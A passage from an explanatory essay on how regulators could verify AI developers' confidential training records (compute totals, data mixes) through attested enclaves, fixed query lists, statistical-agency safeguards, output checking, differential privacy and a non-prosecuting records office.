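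The regulator can cheat by hiding extra information in a query's output. Suppose Alpha's data mix has 20 sources and the regulator wants each weight to the nearest 0.1%. Each weight takes about ten bits, so a standard 64-bit number can hold at least five of them. A program that is supposed to return four average utilisation rates could therefore hide all 20 weights in their digits.

The safest output is a yes or no, or a choice from a short list of ranges. The clean room should also release every answer at a fixed time, because a program could otherwise leak information through how long it runs.

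### What attested hardware proves

A signature on the result proves little if Alpha holds the signing key. A secure enclave is a more neutral place to run the query. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. The host can still switch the enclave off, so the rules should treat an interrupted query as a failed check.

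*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can check what an enclave is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip then signs the hashes together with a random number that the regulator has just sent, so that Alpha can't reuse an old statement.

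The regulator compares the hashes in this signed statement, called an attestation, with those of the software it expects. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, the regulator can calculate the expected hashes itself. The attestation also includes a fresh public key, which the regulator uses to encrypt messages so that only the enclave can read them.

The signature proves that a genuine chip loaded this particular software, but not that the software is harmless or that the records are real. Guo and colleagues point out that ordinary attestations usually omit a hash of the data, which may not be available when the enclave starts. The attested program therefore has to check the data against Alpha's Merkle root.

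Small gaps in the software can also defeat the protection. Before WhatsApp launched a feature that processes private messages in enclaves, the security firm Trail of Bits found several vulnerabilities that undermined the feature's privacy. Meta has fixed them all. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits warns that any input the chip doesn't measure can become a vulnerability.

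Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. If the maker mishandled its certification keys, someone could forge an attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the manufacturer to break the guarantees, and that users can judge whether either has a reason to do so. Nvidia sells many chips to AI developers, which gives it some reason to please them, although a proven forgery would badly damage its business.

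Attackers may be able to extract secrets from an enclave without the maker's help. Guo and colleagues cite many attacks that did this through side channels, such as patterns in how a program uses memory. Alpha could use a stolen attestation key to sign a false answer. Guo and colleagues propose an "exclave", which guarantees that a program ran correctly but doesn't hide data from the machine's operator. This would suit a clean room on Alpha's premises, because Alpha already knows its own records. However, it requires changes to the chip's firmware, and Alpha could read anything the regulator sent in.

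Google DeepMind tested an enclave with real secrets in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran unpublished prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined's earlier trial with Anthropic had protected only public files, as OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

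The technical report gives neither the scores nor the running time, but it openly describes the compromises. AVERI accepted that Gemini relied on proprietary code the evaluators couldn't fully inspect. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own service verified the attestation. Google also owned the model and the cloud, so at several points the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing. A regulator should at least verify the attestation itself and, if possible, use another company's cloud.

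A clean room for training records would be easier to build than one for a large model. Ordinary processors can add up a step log, whereas the Gemini pilot needed an Nvidia H100, and the largest models would need many such chips working together.

### The MIRI design

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a design meant to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. It is for rival states such as the United States and China, which might each expect the other to tamper with chips at the factory. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

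The party being checked keeps the records themselves, and the verifier holds only signed hashes of them, which network taps produce. The verifier can later pick some of the hashes at random, and the party being checked must then load the matching records into a small, isolated cluster in its own building.

The cluster has at least three sets of computers from different suppliers. The checked party trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. Each set confirms that the records match the hashes, repeats the computation and applies the agreed tests. The cluster releases an answer only if all the sets produce the same one. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the checked party fails immediately. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a hardware error.

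An optical splitter sends the same outgoing signal to both sides. It is little more than fused glass fibres, with no electronics that could conceal tampering. The checked party retransmits the signal to remove any message hidden in its timing or brightness. A copy goes back to the verifier's computers, which confirm that the content is unchanged.

The verifier's computers could still leak information by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The three sets would then disagree and nothing would be released, but the verifier could learn one bit from the lack of output. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

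The design has not been built yet, and it also requires guards, inspections and shielding against radio signals. It is better suited to monitoring models in use than to monitoring training, because the traffic between training chips is much heavier. The taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or handle that traffic, perhaps by sampling it. A domestic regulator probably doesn't need all this. It could use the central idea by having Alpha and the AI Office each bring a computer to Alpha's premises, run the same query on both, and release the answer only if the results match.

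### Twenty questions about one total

Honest answers also leak information. Suppose the AI Office knows only that the invented run used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It asks whether the total is above the midpoint, 5.5×10^25, and the "no" rules out the upper half. It then asks about 3.25×10^25, the midpoint of what remains, and continues in the same way. Each answer gives at most one bit, and k answers reduce the range to

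(9×10^25) / 2^k

After six questions, the AI Office knows that the total is between 1.14×10^25 and 1.28×10^25 FLOP. After 20, the range is 8.6×10^19 FLOP wide, which is less than a millionth of its original width and equal to the compute of about seven training steps.

The questions are so effective because the AI Office chooses each one after seeing the last answer. If it had to submit all 20 thresholds together, they would divide the range into only 21 parts. With equal spacing, it would learn only that the total was between 1×10^25 and 1.43×10^25. Requiring all the questions at once would be useless, however, if the AI Office could ask any yes-or-no question, because it could ask for each of the first 20 binary digits of the total.

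A public list of permitted queries closes that loophole. For compute, the list might only let the regulator ask whether a training run passed the legal thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The answers place the run in one of four ranges, so the regulator learns at most two bits, however often it repeats the questions. Other developers and independent researchers could also check the query programs for flaws before anyone ran them.

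The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot with a similar fixed list of queries. The pilot offers counts, averages, cross-tabulations and a few other standard analyses, and adds statistical noise to the results. Developers can work out from a fixed list what the regulator won't check, so the AI Office would still need a way to run an unlisted query when it had specific grounds.

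A query budget can limit what these unlisted queries reveal. The budget should be measured in bits, because a program that returns a number with three significant digits reveals about ten times as much as one that returns yes or no. Cankaya mentions a system in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer can carry two bits, so 100 answers could in principle convey the 200 bits of Alpha's data mix.

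Limits on the number of questions a regulator may ask are hard to administer. If the AI Office and a Californian agency could each ask ten questions about the same total and shared their answers, they would have 20 answers between them. Questions about different secrets can also overlap, since anyone who knows the parameter count and the token count can calculate the compute. A regulator that had used all its questions could not follow up a tip from an employee, so a court should be able to grant more.

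### Who reviews the query

If Alpha reviews a query that searches for one named novel, it learns what the regulator suspects. It could then prepare its witnesses and delete emails, though it can't rewrite records it has already committed to. Partly for this reason, the European Commission can have logging disabled when it accesses a model. If Alpha doesn't review the query, it can't tell whether the program would secretly copy out its mixture weights.

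Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, data owners could approve or refuse each question. That veto is reasonable for voluntary research, but a regulator can't give one to a company it is investigating. Beers and Toner suggest legislation that would require companies to comply with important research they would rather decline.

The regulator can often avoid the conflict by separating the program from the text it searches for. Alpha would review a general program that searches the training data for passages from any text it is given and returns "few", "some" or "most". The AI Office would then encrypt the novel and send it straight to the enclave. Alpha could confirm that a single answer wouldn't reveal its data mix, without learning which book the AI Office had submitted. The evaluators in the Gemini pilot kept their prompts from Google in much the same way.

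The AI Office could abuse these searches to find out which public collections Alpha used, so the enclave should limit how many texts the Office can search for. It should also keep a salted hash of each text, so that a court could later make the AI Office show what it had searched for. Regular searches with decoy texts would stop Alpha from guessing that a new investigation had begun.

Sometimes the program would reveal what the regulator suspects. Trask and colleagues describe software for these cases that lets one side hide parts of its code from the other. The enclave guarantees that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The program therefore can't open a secret network connection, but it could still encode a secret in its permitted answer, so the limits on output are still needed.

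Alternatively, an independent reviewer could read the regulator's program and tell Alpha only whether the program's output stays within the agreed limits. The reviewer would see the program but none of Alpha's records, so they would have far less to leak than an auditor. Alpha would have to accept the reviewer's judgement, and if the reviewer missed a message hidden in the output, it could reveal Alpha's data mix.

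## Statistical data enclaves and the Five Safes

In a clean room, the regulator's program reads the developer's records but no outsider does. Statistics agencies allow more access, letting approved researchers read confidential business and personal records inside secure facilities, where staff check whatever the researchers want to take out. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs one such facility, the Secure Research Service. In the United States, the Census Bureau and its partners run more than 30 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, mostly at universities.

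ONS developed a framework for designing this kind of access in 2003, to describe the laboratory that preceded its present service. The framework got its current name, the Five Safes, from a phrase that someone in New Zealand typed into Google ten years later. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes* (2016), explain the questions it asks:

- **Safe projects:** Is this an appropriate use of the data?
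- **Safe people:** Can the agency trust the researchers to use it properly?
- **Safe settings:** Does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- **Safe data:** Could someone identify a person or company from the data itself?
- **Safe outputs:** Do the results reveal anything confidential?

Safety is a matter of degree in the Five Safes, and strong protection on one question can make up for weak protection on another. An agency can't control who downloads a public file, so it has to remove almost all identifying detail before releasing it. It can show researchers much more detail in a supervised room.

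### Projects

Desai and colleagues want agencies to answer each question separately. If an official says that epidemiologists may use a dataset "depending on the facility", she has confused the purpose with the setting. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, argue that purpose should come first, because that is where an agency decides whether the expected benefit to society outweighs the loss of privacy. Most of the other questions concern how to carry out that decision.

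The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees ONS, accredits each project under the Digital Economy Act 2017. The research must serve the public interest, and the researchers must publish their results. In the US, a project that uses the Census Bureau's own confidential data must also benefit the Bureau's work, for example by improving a survey.

For training records, the project would be the regulator's question. A request for Alpha's data manifest to check a compute claim should fail the project test, as it should fail the EU's proportionality test, even if the room is secure. Refusing a good project also has drawbacks, which Desai and colleagues say public bodies rarely consider.

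### People

To become an accredited researcher in the UK, an applicant needs a degree with substantial quantitative content or several years of quantitative research experience. They must also take a course, pass a test and sign a declaration. Accreditation lasts five years. LIMSWiki's *Five Safes* reports that ONS has built its course around the framework since 2003, and that Eurostat and Statistics Canada are among the other agencies that teach it. At the American centres, researchers undergo a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. They face the same penalties as Census Bureau staff, up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, while the maximum prison term in the UK is two years.

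Desai and colleagues doubt that threats of prosecution achieve much, because they know of no national statistics agency that has pursued a criminal case against a researcher. Researchers take the loss of data access or funding more seriously. Most breaches are honest mistakes, and most of the rest come from people who ignored a rule because it was inconvenient. Seniority is a poor predictor of who will behave well.

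Accreditation and training would work for AI oversight too, but the sanctions might not. An economist gains little by leaking a factory's wage bill, but an engineer who has read Alpha's data manifest could be worth a great deal to Beta. If she is leaving for a job there, losing access to the facility won't deter her. An AI regulator would therefore also need to impose a waiting period before such a move. The European Commission's rules don't impose one on its experts.

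### Settings

ONS lets researchers work in approved safe rooms or, for many projects, through a remote connection from an approved organisation. Remote users see the data on their screens, but the files stay on the agency's server. The American centres rely more on locked rooms with terminals that can't reach the internet. Desai and colleagues consider electronic logs more useful than security cameras, which people rarely monitor.

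Strict rules can also lead to absurd results. In one case, researchers had to destroy every copy of a file, including backups, when their project ended, so they uploaded it every morning and removed it every evening before the nightly backup ran.

Some facilities give researchers no direct access to the raw records. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) explains how the framework shaped OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patient records. Researchers write code against dummy data and send it to run on the real records, much as a regulator would send queries to run on a developer's premises.

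### Data

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) did not add the question about data until 2007. The original framework assumed that researchers would see identifiable records, so the other four questions had to provide all the protection.

The usual way to make data safer is to remove names and blur details until each record resembles several others. Under a standard called k-anonymity, at least k records must share each combination of identifying characteristics that appears in the data. If k is ten, an intruder who knows those characteristics has at most a one-in-ten chance of picking the right record.

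De-identification works for patients but badly for large companies, because a country's biggest steelmaker is recognizable from its record even without its name. Perhaps ten companies train the most advanced AI models. To make one developer's record indistinguishable from the other nine, an agency would have to remove everything except the fact that it belongs to a developer. AI oversight would therefore have to work like the original 2003 framework and rely on safe projects, people, settings and outputs rather than safe data.

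### Output checking, with numbers

At ONS, trained staff read each table or chart before releasing it. At the American centres, Census Bureau staff do this for the Bureau's data and refer difficult cases to a review board. Suppose such an office held the compute totals of five developers. In units of 10^24 FLOP, Beta used 60, Alpha used 12, and three smaller companies used 3, 1 and 1. A researcher wants to publish the sum, 77.

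| Rule | Typical limit | Result for the five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | At least ten units behind every figure | Fails, with five |
| Dominance | The largest contributor supplies no more than 50% of the total | Fails, because Beta supplies 78% |
| p% rule | Everyone except the two largest contributors must add up to at least p% of the largest, often 10% | Fails, because 5 is only 8.3% of 60 |

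ONS normally uses the minimum of ten, and the 50% limit comes from European guidelines of 2010. The p% rule protects companies from each other. Alpha knows its own total, so it can subtract 12 from 77 and conclude that Beta used at most 65, which is only 8% above the true figure.

The rules can also fail when an agency applies them to one table at a time. Suppose the office publishes the total for all five developers, 77, and later publishes the total for the four other than Alpha, 65. Anyone can subtract the second figure from the first to get Alpha's exact total, 12, which is called a differencing attack. A minimum count doesn't prevent this, because both totals can include enough companies to pass. Two regulators could also reveal a developer's total by accident if each published a total for the developers in its own jurisdiction and the lists differed by one name.

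To prevent differencing, a checker has to compare every new result with everything already published. Rounding also helps. If the office rounds to the nearest ten, it publishes 80 and 70, and a reader learns only that Alpha used between 0 and 20. The Census Bureau requires researchers to report sample counts under 15 as "fewer than 15", round counts from 15 to 99 to the nearest ten, and round larger counts more coarsely.

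Desai and colleagues distinguish rules-based checking, in which the limits are absolute, from principles-based checking, in which a trained checker can release a table that breaks a limit or block one that satisfies it. They recommend the principles-based approach for research, partly because fixed rules block harmless results and miss harmful ones. A 2015 paper they cite puts the operating costs of the first principles-based system at about a tenth of those of comparable European systems. Fixed rules are better suited to automatic systems, which can't judge context.

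Neither approach fits a regulator's question about Alpha. The answer to "Did Alpha's run exceed 10^25 FLOP?" comes from one company's data, so a minimum count of ten would block it, and so would a sensible checker whose job was to stop anyone learning about individual companies. The checker would instead have to make sure that the result reveals nothing about Alpha beyond the answer to the approved question.

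### Differential privacy

Instead of checking for differencing case by case, an agency can add random noise to every result. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced in 2006, defines how much noise is enough. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and let M be the program that computes the noisy answer. The program satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible answers S,

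P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The smaller ε is, the less any answer can depend on one record. For a count, ε = 1 requires noise with an average size of one. ε adds up over repeated questions, so ten answers at 0.1 each total 1. Differencing fails because the noise in the two totals hides the missing record's contribution.

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, and Apple and Google use it to collect statistics from phones and browsers. The noise it adds barely changes the published population of a city but can noticeably distort that of a single block.

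Five developers are more like a block than a city. If the office had to protect totals of up to 10^26 FLOP at ε = 1, the noise on the sum would average 10^26, which is more than the true sum of 7.7×10^25. A yes-or-no question about Alpha alone would fare no better. At ε = 1, the most accurate permitted answer is right with probability

e / (1 + e) = 73%

No regulator could fine a company on an answer that is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

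Differential privacy does work inside Alpha's own dataset, where each document is one of 10^10. Noise with an average error of one document would hide whether Alpha trained on a particular person's blog post. But the regulator could still measure the public collection's share of the mix almost exactly, which would expose Alpha's trade secret.

### The ICO's report on ten developers

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has already published pooled findings about a group of this size. On 8 October 2026 it reported on a two-year programme supervising developers of foundation models, the general models that many AI products depend on. It had chosen 11 developers for their likelihood of non-compliance, UK market share and use of higher-risk training data. It paused its work with xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system. The other ten had all changed their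 practices or promised to. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

Most of the weaknesses were not attributed to individual companies. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), for example, reports that firms had offered too little evidence that they needed the personal data, hadn't explained whether they could have collected training data differently, and had used vague language in their privacy notices. According to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*, the regulator also found that many developers didn't sufficiently understand whether their training datasets contained personal data.

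Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the separate purposes for which it processes personal data while developing models. Apple said it would add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and to its legitimate interests assessment, in which a company justifies using personal data without consent.

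A reader can work backwards from these remedies. Apple's earlier assessment presumably lacked some of the details it promised to add, and one of the pooled weaknesses was a failure to assess safeguards in detail. Apple therefore probably had that weakness, though it might have had the details in another document. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* explains that the ICO checks for this kind of inference by asking whether a model allows "singling out", which means isolating one person's records, and "linkability", which means identifying someone by combining several records. The ICO applies these tests to people's data in AI models, but the same method works on companies in a report.

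Pooling protects companies least when the evidence is public. Anyone can compare archived copies of the ten companies' privacy notices and see whose language was vague. Pooling works better for unpublished facts, such as which companies didn't know what was in their training data. But if "many" means six out of ten, an outsider would still see a 60% chance that any given company didn't know. Outsiders would suspect the four that did know just as much, which is unfair to them and gives the other six little reason to improve.

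Pooled findings are more useful for changing the law than for helping a court decide whether to fine Alpha, which requires findings about that company. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the regulator thinks current training practices make it hard for developers to comply and is raising the problem with the government. Ministers don't need to know which company struggles most.

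Protecting trade secrets was also fairly easy in this test, because the findings concerned legal documents and privacy procedures. A similar report on compute would have to deal with exact numbers, and readers could subtract one published figure from another to work out a figure that was withheld.

### The American bar on enforcement use

The ICO both supervises companies and punishes them. Lawyers for developers other than xAI will have noticed this, whether or not the ICO's investigation of Grok uses anything that xAI told its supervisory staff.

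The US Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018, applies to data that an agency collects under a promise of purely statistical use. The agency can't use that data in identifiable form for regulatory or law enforcement purposes without the respondent's informed consent. A separate law protects census records. These protections make companies more willing to answer honestly, because their answers can't be used to fine them.

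Congress has had to extend the protection at least once. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission could demand a company's own file copies of its census forms. Congress amended the law the following year to protect those copies too, but the Commission could still seek the same facts from the company's ordinary business records.

An American regulator therefore couldn't put Alpha's training log in a research data centre under these promises and ask whether the run exceeded California's threshold. The question concerns one company's legal duties, so answering it would be a regulatory use even if the answer were just "no". A statistics agency could collect compute totals and publish industry trends, subject to the output rules, but it would have to refuse to tell the regulator whether a particular company's run exceeded the threshold,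 which is what matters most to the regulator.

### A records office that cannot prosecute

A legislature could instead create a separate office to hold training records and answer regulators' questions about individual developers. The office would borrow accredited staff, secure rooms and output checks from the statistics agencies. It would have no power to investigate, fine or prosecute, and it couldn't give the records to anyone with those powers.

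For example, Alpha wrongly considers its larger successor model exempt from SB 53 because it left reinforcement learning out of its compute total. The Attorney General asks the records office whether the training run exceeded 10^26 operations. An accredited analyst adds up the log in a secure room, a second analyst checks the calculation, and the office replies "yes" to both the Attorney General and Alpha. The reply contains no token count, parameter count or exact total.

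Aviation provides a partial precedent. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA's rules forbid it to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA was a good choice because it had technical expertise and no power over pilots. But a pilot's report is useful without the pilot's name, whereas the Attorney General has to know that the answer is about Alpha.

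The legislature would then have to decide what the Attorney General may do with a "yes" answer. If the state could never use the answer against Alpha, Alpha would have little reason to falsify its log, but it could also ignore SB 53 without consequence. If the answer alone could support a fine, developers would treat the office as part of the prosecution and send it as little as possible.

Under a workable compromise, the answer could establish that Alpha must comply from now on and allow the Attorney General to open an investigation, but the Attorney General would have to obtain the evidence for any fine through ordinary legal powers. Alpha could rightly object that the office had told the Attorney General exactly where to look, but this drawback is unavoidable if the office can answer questions about one company. Deliberately false filings should remain punishable, as they are for companies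 that lie to the Census Bureau, because otherwise the office would collect false records.

The office would have to check at least some of the logs against hardware records, because checking outputs can't correct false inputs. Like an auditor shared by many developers, the office would also be an attractive target. Splitting the decryption keys with another institution would help protect against break-ins. To guard against disloyal analysts, the office could keep its staff small, log access in detail and require a paid waiting period before employees could join a developer.

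A later legislature could also remove the bar on enforcement. In 1942 Congress allowed the Census Bureau to share confidential records for the war effort. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found that in 1943 the Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, who had answered the census under a promise of confidentiality. A fixed date for deleting training records would protect developers better than a promise about how the records will be used, because a new law can't expose records that the office has already destroyed.
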